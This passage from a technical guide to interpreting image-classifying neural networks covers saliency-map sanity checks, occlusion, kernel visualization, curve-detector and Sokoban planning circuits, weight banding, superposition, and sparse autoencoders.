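The practical importance of the choice is less clear. Draelos and Carin trained their two altered networks on photographs of 20 kinds of object and report that HiResCAM's distance from the locations behind each score was always 0, while Grad-CAM's never was. This follows from the proof, so it isn't separate evidence: the HiResCAM map is itself the reference. Their survey of 42 crowd workers, who compared the two kinds of map for 250 image-class pairs, is more informative. The workers more often chose Grad-CAM's highlight as larger for 16 of the 20 classes, and as more focused on the object for 18. So people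 tended to prefer the map that departs from the calculation. In chest scans, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart or the body wall for a lung abnormality, where HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might reject a network that was using the right organ.

### Randomizing the weights and the labels

A convincing heatmap may have little to do with what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows that an edge detector, which involves no trained network, produces output much like that of some popular methods for marking important pixels. The paper introduces two tests that can identify methods whose heatmaps depend little on what the network learned.

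The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and recomputes the map. If the map stays the same, it cannot depend on anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, randomizing the weights in 17 stages from the output layer down to the first layer. Both the plain gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels and the Grad-CAM map changed. Inception v3 ends in global average pooling, so the Grad-CAM result also applies to the original class activation map.

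Guided backpropagation's output did not change, even with every weight randomized. The method calculates a gradient for each pixel, but at each ReLU it passes back only positive signals, and only where the ReLU's output was also positive. It resembles Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution, which passes back positive signals regardless of the ReLU's output. Adebayo and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel that found both methods partly reconstruct the input image. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by an enlarged Grad-CAM map to add fine detail, failed in the same way.

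Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. The other, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. After randomization, the signs in both maps no longer matched the originals, but the outline of a bird in the photograph was still visible because multiplying by the image copies its structure into the map. Someone judging by eye could therefore mistake either map for a real explanation.

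In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images, which it could do only by memorizing them. They compared its maps with those of a normally trained network on the same test images. The gradient changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's highlights changed and broke into separate pieces. For a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, although the network with shuffled labels had learned nothing about what a 0 looks like.

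Grad-CAM passed the weight test, but that result depends partly on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues used several, and on one, the structural similarity index, Grad-CAM's maps before and after randomization were about as alike as those of the two guided methods that failed. The index compares local patterns of brightness, so smooth blobs enlarged from a small grid may score high wherever they are, though this is only a guess. Anyone who repeats the test should report more than one measure and show the maps.

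*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) raises a more basic objection, that the choice of images may make the maps from a trained and a random network look alike even if the method works properly. If an image contains one object on an empty background, a correct map should highlight that object, but a random network also responds most strongly there because the rest of the image is empty.

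To test this, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs, and it reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso on this network but both pictures on a random network. They got similar results when they placed handwritten digits next to simple shapes and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The plain gradient also passed these tests.

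The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye and does not cover Grad-CAM. It does show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, which counts against rejecting the method outright. But the method remains unreliable for an ordinary photograph with a single object in the middle, because the map looks the same for a trained and an untrained network and so cannot be used to learn about the training. This is a reason to run the weight test on one's own network and images, preferably images that contain a second object that should not matter.

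Passing both tests is also only weak evidence that a method's maps are accurate, since a program that used the network's weights to generate random dots would pass too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a transformer, another type of image network, and finds little similarity between the maps before and after the weights are changed. It concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test can't establish that.

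### Covering parts of the image

The occlusion test changes the photograph and measures what happens to the score. Zeiler and Fergus used a sliding grey square to check which region drives a channel, and the same procedure works for a class score:

1. Run the original image and record the class score.
2. Cover a square patch, run the image again and subtract the new score from the original.
3. Write the difference at the patch's position on a new map, move the patch and repeat.

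A positive value means covering the region lowered the score, so the region was evidence for the class. A negative value may point to an object that supports another class. In the example with activations of 3 and 1 and weights of +1 and −1, suppose covering a region sets its activation to 0 and leaves the other unchanged. Covering the first region lowers the score from 2 to −1, a difference of 3. Covering the second raises it from 2 to 3, a difference of −1. These differences match the HiResCAM values, and computing them requires no gradients.

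Covering part of a photograph with a grey square adds four edges and a flat surface, and some channels will respond to them. Repeating the test with a blurred patch or one filled with the image's average colour helps separate the effect of removing the object from the effect of adding the square. The size of the patch matters too. Selvaraju and colleagues tried widths from 10 to 90 pixels and found 35 a good compromise between sharp and smooth results. If an image contains two dogs, covering only one may have little effect because the other still provides enough evidence, so both can look unimportant.

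The inspector should record the score rather than the probability. With two classes, a lead of 10 in the score gives a probability of 0.99995. If covering the dog's head reduces the lead to 8, the probability is still 0.9997, so the head appears irrelevant when judged by the probability.

Occlusion is slow. Centring a patch on every pixel of a 224 × 224 image takes 50,176 forward passes, and moving it eight pixels at a time still takes 784. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. To test how well Grad-CAM approximates occlusion, Selvaraju and colleagues computed rank correlations between the two kinds of map on 2,510 photographs. The average was 0.254, where 1 means the same ranking of locations and 0 means no relation. Guided backpropagation reached 0.168. This supports their claim that Grad-CAM is the more faithful method, but its agreement with occlusion is still poor.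 The best result, 0.261, came from guided Grad-CAM, which failed the weight test. Even a map that only outlines the object can correlate somewhat with occlusion, since covering the object usually lowers the score. When a conclusion matters, running the occlusion test on the images in question is better than relying on an average correlation.

### What a heatmap leaves out

The final maps of VGG have 14 × 14 positions, so each cell is 16 pixels wide on a 224-pixel-wide image. GoogLeNet's original 7 × 7 grid has cells twice as wide. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM missed bicycles in one photograph, possibly because their frames are too thin for the grid. Maps from earlier layers have finer grids but located objects less well, because their channels respond to smaller patterns. Guided Grad-CAM shows details such as a cat's stripes, but these come from guided backpropagation and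 may appear whether or not the network uses them.

A heatmap scaled to its own maximum also doesn't show how high the class scored. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat imperceptibly so that VGG classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" fell to less than one in a quadrillion, yet the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. They regard this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust, but someone who saw only that map could not have known that the network gave "tiger cat" almost no probability. Printing the class score beside every map provides this information.

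A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a classification, but not which property of that part the network used. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using 250 images of each from a search engine. It reached only 82% accuracy on new images, and the heatmaps highlighted faces and hair. The network could have been using hair length, make-up, facial expression or the edge of a cap. Its errors and the training data suggested that it was relying on gender. It often mistook female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, and in the training images 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After Selvaraju and colleagues added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%, and the new heatmaps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

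When the classes differ in something other than location, a heatmap may not help. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (Zheng, Helian and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that classifies images of bacterial colony clusters by the number of colonies, from one to six, or as dirt. On average it classified 83% of validation images correctly. In one representative run, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.96 for single colonies but 0.43 for groups of four and 0.32 for groups of five. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues compared six kinds of heatmap on the training images.

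They judged the maps by eye and considered Eigen-CAM the most accurate. Grad-CAM overlapped little with the colony, while HiResCAM and the other four variants followed it more closely. Draelos and Carin warn against this kind of comparison because it assumes that the network used the colony. The images were black outside the colony, but the black margin could itself be informative, since every crop has a border of fixed width around a cluster of varying size. HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't cover this network, which has two fully connected layers. Eigen-CAM can locate the cluster, but it doesn't use the class score. It displays the strongest shared pattern in the final maps (their first principal component), so its maps for "four colonies" and "five colonies" are identical and cannot explain the count.

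Zheng and colleagues conclude that none of the six shows a direct causal link between the colony and its class. They diagnosed the errors from other evidence. The network mostly confused neighbouring colony counts, and when they plotted its final outputs, the groups of three to six colonies formed almost a single cloud. They also suspected uneven class sizes, so they retrained the network on equal numbers of images from each class. The overall F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.76, and the score for groups of five stayed at 0.32. Equalizing the classes also removed about three quarters of the training images, so the comparison is less clean, but it gives no sign that the imbalance was the main problem. They left heatmaps out of this experiment because the first round had revealed so little.

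## Reading the kernels and weights

Heatmaps show which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but the kernels determine which patterns each channel responds to. An inspector can display the first layer's kernels as small colour pictures, while deeper kernels take more preparation.

### Pictures of first-layer kernels

AlexNet's first layer has 96 kernels of 11 × 11 pixels. Each kernel has a red, a green and a blue slice, so it can be plotted as a small colour image. Weights can be negative, so plotting programs usually map 0 to the middle of the brightness range, the largest positive weight to full brightness and an equally large negative weight to black.

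The colours of a tile can be misleading. Suppose a kernel has weights of 0.2 for red, −0.2 for green and 0 for blue at every position. Its tile is bright pink, but the channel responds to how much more red than green a patch contains. A pure red patch excites it as much as a pink one does, and a yellow patch, which has equal red and green, produces a response of 0.

Krizhevsky and colleagues published a picture of all 96 kernels. Many tiles have parallel light and dark stripes of a certain width and angle, and others have blobs of colour. The network was too large for one graphics processor, so two processors held 48 kernels each. The tiles from one processor are mostly grey, and those from the other are mostly coloured. In a grey tile, the three slices are nearly equal, so the channel responds to brightness whatever the colour. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that this division appeared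 in every run, regardless of the random initial weights, although the processors could swap roles.

The wiring partly explains this division. Each second-layer channel receives input only from first-layer channels on its own processor, so it helps to have kernels that are useful together on the same processor. This doesn't explain why the network divides its kernels by colour instead of, say, by the angle of the stripes. The paper also doesn't give the number of runs or a measure of how complete the division was.

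### What defective kernels suggest

Random speckle in a tile is often left over from the initial weights. It can mean that training stopped too early, or that the images had little effect on these weights. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so removes leftovers that don't help lower the loss. If speckle remains after a long run, the decay may have been too weak.

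A tile that is mid-grey all over has weights close to 0, and its channel outputs little except the bias. With a dying ReLU, by contrast, the kernel can have a clear pattern while a negative bias keeps the sum below 0. The tile then looks normal but the activation map is blank, so an inspector should check both.

Two tiles with the same pattern suggest that the layer has more kernels than it needs, but some apparent duplicates are useful. Kernels with rows of −1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, −1 are negatives of each other, so after ReLU one map shows only edges that go from dark to bright and the other only those that go from bright to dark. With a stride of 4, a copy shifted by two pixels is also useful because it is centred on positions that the original skips.

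Zeiler and Fergus redesigned AlexNet partly because of defects they saw in its first-layer kernels. The kernels showed very fine and very broad patterns but few of medium width, and some kernels were dead. After they reduced the kernels from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and halved the stride, the kernels were more distinct and fewer were dead.

Aliasing caused the artefacts in the second layer. If stripes repeat every five pixels, a stride of 4 samples them at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, which are at points 0, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of the five-pixel cycle. The map therefore repeats every five cells, as it would for stripes 20 pixels apart, and later layers can't distinguish the two. A stride of 2 takes two and a half samples per cycle, which is enough to distinguish them. Zeiler and Fergus changed the kernel size and the stride together, so their lower error rate doesn't show how much each change contributed.

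They also noticed during training that the weights in a few first-layer kernels had grown much larger than those in the rest. They calculated each kernel's root mean square (the square root of its average squared weight) and scaled any kernel above 0.1 back to 0.1. For a kernel at 0.4, this divides every weight by 4 and leaves the pattern unchanged. Anyone who plots all the tiles on one brightness scale should look for such kernels, because one kernel with very large weights can make the others appear blank.

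Kernel tiles can look clean before training has finished. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while the upper layers took 40 to 50.

### Gabor filters and a network without them

The striped tiles in AlexNet resemble Gabor filters, which engineers designed by hand for image recognition before networks learned their own kernels. A Gabor filter is a wave multiplied by a bell curve, so its stripes fade away from the centre. For vertical stripes, the weight at position (x, y) is

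exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²) · cos(2πx/λ + φ)

where λ is the distance from one stripe to the next, σ sets the width of the bell curve and φ shifts the stripes sideways beneath it. Rotating the coordinates gives stripes at other angles. With λ = 4, σ = 1.5 and φ = 0, the middle row of a 5 × 5 filter is −0.41, 0, 1, 0, −0.41, which responds to a thin bright line. Changing φ to −90 degrees gives 0, −0.80, 0, 0.80, 0, which detects edges much as the −1, 0, 1 kernel does.

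Many networks trained on photographs learn first-layer kernels of this kind, but not every network does. In chapter 6 of his online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen trains a small network on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. He displays its 20 first-layer kernels, each 5 × 5 pixels. Many have clear light and dark regions, which random weights would be unlikely to produce. Nielsen finds it hard to say more about what the kernels detect, but he notes that they are certainly not Gabor filters.

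Nielsen's final system, which combines several such networks, classified 9,967 of 10,000 test digits correctly, so kernels can be hard to read even in a network that works well. His kernels may differ from AlexNet's because a 5 × 5 kernel has little room for stripes, or because pen strokes on a blank background lack the textures of photographs. We can't tell which from his example alone. He also draws larger weights as darker squares, the reverse of the usual scale, so checking the legend helps when comparing kernels from different sources.

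### Grouping the input channels of a deeper kernel

A second-layer kernel that takes in 64 channels has 64 slices, too many to show in a single colour image, which has only three channels. Each slice is also hard to interpret without knowing what its input channel responds to. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes ways to handle both problems, with examples from GoogLeNet, called InceptionV1 in the paper.

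They begin by reducing the input channels to three groups with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). Take a kernel with three positions in a row and four input channels:

```
            channel 1   channel 2   channel 3   channel 4

left            2           1           0           0
middle          0           0           0           0
right           0           0           4           2
```

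Two groups are enough to reproduce this table. Group A has weights of 2 and 1 on channels 1 and 2, and group B has weights of 2 and 1 on channels 3 and 4. Group A has a strength of 1 on the left, group B has a strength of 2 on the right, and all other strengths are 0. If A is shown in red and B in green, the kernel's tile is red on the left, black in the middle and a brighter green on the right. A few groups rarely reproduce a real kernel exactly, so the algorithm searches for the three that come closest.

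The strengths can't be negative, so the program can display them as brightness. Voss and colleagues use a one-sided version that restricts only the strengths, so the weights inside a group can still be positive or negative.

The tiles quickly show whether a layer has learned any spatial structure, but not what the groups stand for. Red in one kernel may also represent a different group from red in another unless the program factorizes both together. Voss and colleagues factorized the kernels of six channels together, each of which responds to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. Two groups of earlier channels, one for fine patterns and one for smooth ones, accounted for much of the weights of all six. The six kernels mainly arrange these two groups in different directions.

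### Naming both ends of a weight

To look at individual connections, the inspector chooses an output channel, picks the input channels with the largest weights to it, and plots the slice of weights for each one. Voss and colleagues then put feature visualizations (synthesized images) of the input and output channels beside each slice. They compare these images to variable names that someone adds while working out what a compiled program does.

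The same technique can summarize all the input channels at one position. For a channel that responds to cars, Voss and colleagues used the weights at each kernel position to synthesize an image that excites the corresponding combination of inputs. The resulting grid of images shows windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. An image would be misleading if its position responded to several unrelated things, because it would have to represent them all.

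Looking only at the largest weights can also miss important contributions, because a hundred weights of 0.02 can together contribute as much as one weight of 2. Voss and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of a network's behaviour depends on the long tail of small weights. The size of the inputs matters too. A weight of 0.1 on a channel that often reaches 50 contributes 5 when it does, while a weight of 1 on a channel that rarely exceeds 2 rarely contributes more than 2. Multiplying each weight by its input channel's typical activation therefore gives a better ranking than using the weights alone.

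Pruning is another way to choose connections. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) scores connections by their importance to a chosen channel and removes the least important ones, while trying to preserve the channel's response. Because it removes whole kernel slices instead of individual weights, the remaining connections can be drawn as a diagram.

### Multiplying layers together

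Sometimes the input channels are hard to interpret. GoogLeNet has bottleneck layers, which reduce many channels to a few before a large kernel to save computation. These few channels often respond to several unrelated things. Voss and colleagues skip such layers by using expanded weights, which connect a channel directly to a channel two or more layers earlier.

Suppose two successive layers each have one channel and the kernel −1, 1. The first outputs the difference between neighbouring pixels, and the second outputs the difference between neighbouring differences. For pixels a, b and c, the result is (c − b) − (b − a) = a − 2b + c, so the expanded kernel is 1, −2, 1. It responds to a dark line between brighter pixels, which is hard to see from either kernel alone. With many channels, the inspector multiplies the weights along each path from input to output and adds the products. The inspector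 can also get these numbers by replacing each nonlinear operation, such as ReLU, with a linear one and computing the gradient of the output with respect to the input.

Expanded weights helped explain a GoogLeNet channel that responds to black-and-white patches. Its strongest inputs are several channels that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanded weights from one layer further back show that these inputs together detect the absence of colour in the centre.

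Leaving out ReLU can also make a real connection disappear. GoogLeNet has boundary detectors, which respond where fine texture meets smooth texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. In a simplified version, an early channel measures fine texture on the left and right. Two middle channels compare the sides, and the boundary detector adds their outputs.

| | Weight on left texture | Weight on right texture |
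|---|---|---|
| Middle channel A | 1 | −1 |
| Middle channel B | −1 | 1 |
| Expanded weight (A + B) | 0 | 0 |

The detector depends entirely on fine texture, even though its expanded weights for fine texture are 0. If there is fine texture only on the left, A gives 1 and B gives −1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the detector outputs 1. It also outputs 1 if there is fine texture only on the right, and 0 if there is fine texture on both sides.

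Two channels can therefore be connected even when the expanded weight between them is near 0. Voss and colleagues suggest calculating the gradient on a particular image, where the active ReLUs are known, or searching for the largest possible gradient of the later channel with respect to the earlier one.

### How a network detects curves

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call a set of features and the weights that connect them a "circuit". The best-studied circuit leads to ten curve detectors in 3b, an early layer of GoogLeNet. We can interpret the weights leading to these channels only if we are fairly sure that the channels detect curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested this in several ways in *Curve Detectors*.

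They focused on channel 379, which is active at about 11% of positions. Many of its top photographs are of clocks, so the channel could have been mislabeled. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image crops from across the activation range into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and unrelated images. The groups separated well by activation, and the strongest activations came from clear curves.

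Strong activations are rare, though. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted the images by how much they add to the channel's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, and found faint curves in some of the images that Cammarata had classed as unrelated. Their explanation is plausible, but 45% is a large remainder, and one of the researchers did the sorting.

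Drawings gave clearer evidence because the researchers could vary one property at a time. The detectors responded to drawn curves with a wide range of radii, regardless of colour, and some drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Each channel responded most strongly to curves facing one direction, and the ten together covered nearly every direction. But barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so "curve detector" describes a channel's general behaviour, not its exact response to every curve.

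The weights show how the network builds these channels. The layers before 3b already contain detectors for lines and small curves. A large curve consists of short pieces that each point in a slightly different direction, so a channel can detect it by checking for suitable pieces along its path. *Zoom In* shows that the weights from small curves facing the same way are positive along the arc, while those from small curves facing the opposite way are negative. For an arch, the two slices look roughly like this:

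```
small arches        small bowls
(same way)          (opposite way)

0  +  +  +  0       0  -  -  -  0
+  +  0  +  +       -  -  0  -  -
+  0  0  0  +       -  0  0  0  -
```

A detector that prefers a different direction has the same pattern, rotated. The negative weights help keep the channel from responding to any line that happens to cross the right positions.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation by building their own curve detectors. They wrote a program that set the weights of several layers according to the rules they had worked out, without training the layers or copying GoogLeNet's weights. Across a range of radii and directions, the hand-written channels responded to drawn curves approximately as GoogLeNet's did.

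This is good evidence that the rules are enough to detect curves, and it is harder to achieve than a plausible description of a diagram. But a similar response to drawn curves doesn't prove that the trained network uses only these rules. The hand-written version is less robust to colour and texture, so it leaves out some of what makes the trained detectors work on photographs.

### Stripes across a whole layer

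Factorized kernels can also reveal patterns that affect an entire layer. When Ludwig Schubert plotted a network's last convolutional layer this way, nearly every kernel had the same horizontal stripes, and he thought there was a bug. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) investigates the cause.

A striped kernel's weights change from top to bottom but hardly at all from left to right. The stripes appear in GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and VGG19 but not in AlexNet, which has no pooling across all positions before its fully connected layers. Petrov and colleagues suspected that the stripes preserve information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise discard.

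Suppose a channel for blue has a single column, with values 1, 1, 0, 0 for a photograph with sky at the top and 0, 0, 1, 1 for one with water at the bottom. A kernel with weights of 1 and 1 gives 2, 1, 0 for the sky and 0, 1, 2 for the water. Both outputs average 1, so averaging removes the difference between the photographs. A kernel with weights of 1 and −1, followed by ReLU, gives 0, 1, 0 for the sky and 0, 0, 0 for the water, which average 1/3 and 0.

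To test the idea, Petrov and colleagues trained a simplified network on ImageNet, with global average pooling at the end, and changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Result in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|
| None | Horizontal stripes |
| Rotate every image by 90 degrees | Vertical stripes |
| Remove the global average pooling | No stripes |
| Average only from left to right | No stripes, but clear ones in the layer before |

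The stripes turn with the photographs, which rules out a numerical fault in the program and suggests that they come from something in the images that differs between up and down, such as sky and ground. Removing the pooling lets the final layer give each position its own weight, so earlier kernels no longer have to encode height. But it also gave the final layer 49 times as many parameters, and the network overfitted to its training images, so the change affected more than how the network handles position. Averaging only from left to right preserves height in the final layer, which fits the disappearance of the stripes there, but the researchers were surprised that stripes appeared one layer earlier.

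They repeated the first two changes in GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and VGG19. Rotation turned the stripes in all three. Removing the pooling eliminated the stripes in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 but not in VGG19, so pooling can't be the whole explanation. The results still connect a choice designers make before training to a visible pattern in the trained weights, which few studies of individual channels have done. Petrov and colleagues don't recommend any design change, and they doubt that inspecting networks has led to many significant improvements since Zeiler and Fergus promoted the idea.

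### Kernels that extend a plan

Kernels can process information that isn't visible in the current image. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a convolutional network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned from rewards for solving levels, and nobody gave it a planning procedure.

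The network is recurrent, so it keeps values from one step to the next. It has three convolutional layers with 32 channels each and runs through them three times before every move. The input has one pixel per square of the board, and the activation maps keep that size, so each activation corresponds to a square. Some maps are shifted by a square or two, and the researchers had to correct for this before they could interpret the maps.

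They compared every map with the moves that the network later made. Activations in 59 of the 96 channels represent future movements, and they call these 59 "path channels". If a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the player will probably push a box to the right from there. These labels are easier to check than "curve" or "fur" because the record of the game shows whether the push happened.

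Knowing what the channels represent made it possible to read the kernels between them. In simplified form, the kernel slice from a "box right" channel back to itself has a middle row of 1, 0, 0 and zeros elsewhere. Each square receives the value of its left neighbour, so the activations 0, 1, 0, 0 produce 0, 0, 1, 0. Combined with the existing activation, this gives 0, 1, 1, 0, which makes the planned path one square longer. Other slices extend a path backwards from the target. Slices that connect different directions let a path turn, but their weights are smaller, so paths tend to continue straight.

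The paths begin near the boxes, targets and player. To see how, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the two input layers by the kernels of the next layer. The input layers have no nonlinear step, such as a ReLU, between them, so the combined weights are exact except at the borders, and the misleading cancellation seen in the boundary detector can't occur. Two 4 × 4 kernels followed by a 3 × 3 kernel combine into a single 9 × 9 kernel, which applies to the coloured pixels and can be displayed like an AlexNet tile.

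Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that stop a path. The extension kernels also carry these values back along a path that has hit a wall, weakening that path so another can replace it. Where two directions compete at the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker through negative weights between their channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by changing the network in several ways. They first erased what groups of channels had kept from earlier steps, but let the network recompute the channels' values from the latest image. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. When they erased only 37 random path channels, to match the size of the other group, the rate still fell by 41.3%.

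They then edited activations to make the network choose a different move. Editing the channels for box movements succeeded in 86.3% of cases, and editing those for the player's movements succeeded in 53.2%. The second figure is lower partly because the test included moves where the player was pushing a box and the player channels had little influence. Earlier researchers had trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the plan from many channels together. Edits based on those probes succeeded in 82.5% of cases for boxes and 20.7% for the player.

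The researchers also tested the mechanism more directly in two ways. In a level with two equally good routes, one planned route normally suppresses the other. When they set the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels to 0, both routes stayed active. In another level, they made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a path straight through it. They repeated this second edit on transitions from 512 levels in which a planned path had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that represent distant moves, but only 48.9% for channels that represent the next few moves. Taufeeque and colleagues note that negative values have other roles in the short-term channels, which would explain the lower figure, but they did not separate these cases.

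The kernels also showed why the network failed on large boards. It had learned on 10 × 10 boards, and on larger ones its long paths faded before they connected. If each step passed on 80% of the activation, for example, only 11% would remain after ten steps. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 80% to 96%, leaving 66% after ten steps.

When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the network's stored values by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, compared with 15 × 15 before, and a 40 × 40 version of another level. The network's final layer fits only the original board size, so on larger boards they replaced it with a small classifier that chooses the next move. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 level as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4. For reproducing the result,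 1.2 is therefore the better value to try first.

Twenty-one channels still have no label, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and move another. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the network's plan for no apparent reason.

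## Handling channels that carry several features

Reading a kernel depends on knowing what its input channels respond to, but some channels, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. For example, the photographs that most strongly activate channel 55 in layer 4e of GoogLeNet fall into three groups: cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. *Zoom In* uses feature visualization to argue that these groups don't share some property that people overlook. The synthesized images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing that links them.

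A channel's top nine patches may show only one of the groups of images it responds to, as with the channel that responds to dogs and printed flowers. The inspector should therefore also look at patches with mid-range activations, then describe and check each group separately.

Polysemantic channels also make weights harder to read. If a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, one kernel slice represents 25 possible connections, and the inspector can't separate them. In a class activation map, a large contribution from channel 55 could come from a cat or a car.

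### Storing more features than channels

*Zoom In* traces one case through the weights. Layer 4c of GoogLeNet has a channel that detects cars and little else. The next layer has no such channel and instead spreads the car feature over several channels that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can still distinguish them. Sharing channels this way means the network needs fewer of them.

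Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the term superposition for representing more features than a layer has dimensions. Each channel is one dimension, and a feature is a direction, meaning a particular mixture of channel values. Two channels can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

```
             channel 1    channel 2

feature A       1            0
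feature B      -0.5          0.87
feature C      -0.5         -0.87
```

The example allows negative activations, like those in a layer before its ReLU. If only A is present, with a strength of 1, the channels have the values 1 and 0. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each channel value by the matching number in that feature's row and adds the results. The reading for A is (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1. For B it is (1 × −0.5) + (0 × 0.87) = −0.5, and for C it is also −0.5. B and C are absent, so their readings should be 0. This error of −0.5, called interference, equals the cosine of 120 degrees.

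| Features present | Channel values | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

ReLU removes the interference completely when one feature is present. When two are present, the right features appear in the readings at half their strength. When three are present, they cancel, and the layer's output is the same as if none were present. Superposition therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

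Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze five features through two dimensions and reconstruct them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) writes this model as

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x holds the feature strengths, each column of W is one feature's direction and b is a bias. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they interfere by +0.31, which ReLU alone doesn't remove. A bias of −0.31 would remove it but would also lower a correct reading of 1 to 0.69. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of these results apply to real networks.

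A polysemantic channel also doesn't prove that a layer uses superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that rotating the feature directions is enough to make channels polysemantic. Suppose two channels store two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both channels respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles.

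### Rotating the channels

In an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, Bau and colleagues found that individual channels were easier to interpret than random mixtures of channels. Earlier researchers had reported no difference, which is what we would expect if features could lie in any direction. Bau and colleagues multiplied the 256 activations at each position of the last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix, so that every new channel was a mixture of all the old ones. They then used Network Dissection to count the distinct concepts that matched at least one channel. The rotated layer had 80% fewer, and partial rotations caused smaller drops.

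The rotation loses no information, so if the later layers first undo it, the network gives exactly the same outputs. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, also tested whether later layers can learn from rotated channels. It froze the convolutional layers of a scene classifier with an accuracy of 50.3% and trained new fully connected layers on top. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original channels and 51.7% with the rotated ones. Ten repeats of the full rotation, on networks trained on scenes and on ImageNet, also reduced the number of matched concepts in every comparison.

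Inspecting channels is a reasonable place to start because training aligns some features with them. This probably happens because ReLU acts on each channel separately, which gives the channel directions a special role. But an accurate network can still have channels that are hard to interpret. The experiment compared channels only with random directions, so carefully chosen directions might be easier to interpret than channels.

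### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions without a list of concepts. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. On a convolutional network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run many photographs through the trained network, whose weights stay fixed. At each position, collect the values of all the channels into one vector, x. A layer with 512 channels and a 14 × 14 grid gives 196 vectors of 512 numbers per photograph.
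2. Encode each vector as f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c). The entries of f are called latents. There are usually several times as many latents as channels.
3. Keep most latents at 0. One way is to add a penalty, λ times the sum of the latents, to the cost. Another, called TopK, keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to 0.
4. Rebuild the vector as x̂ = W_d f + b. Each column of W_d is the direction that belongs to one latent.
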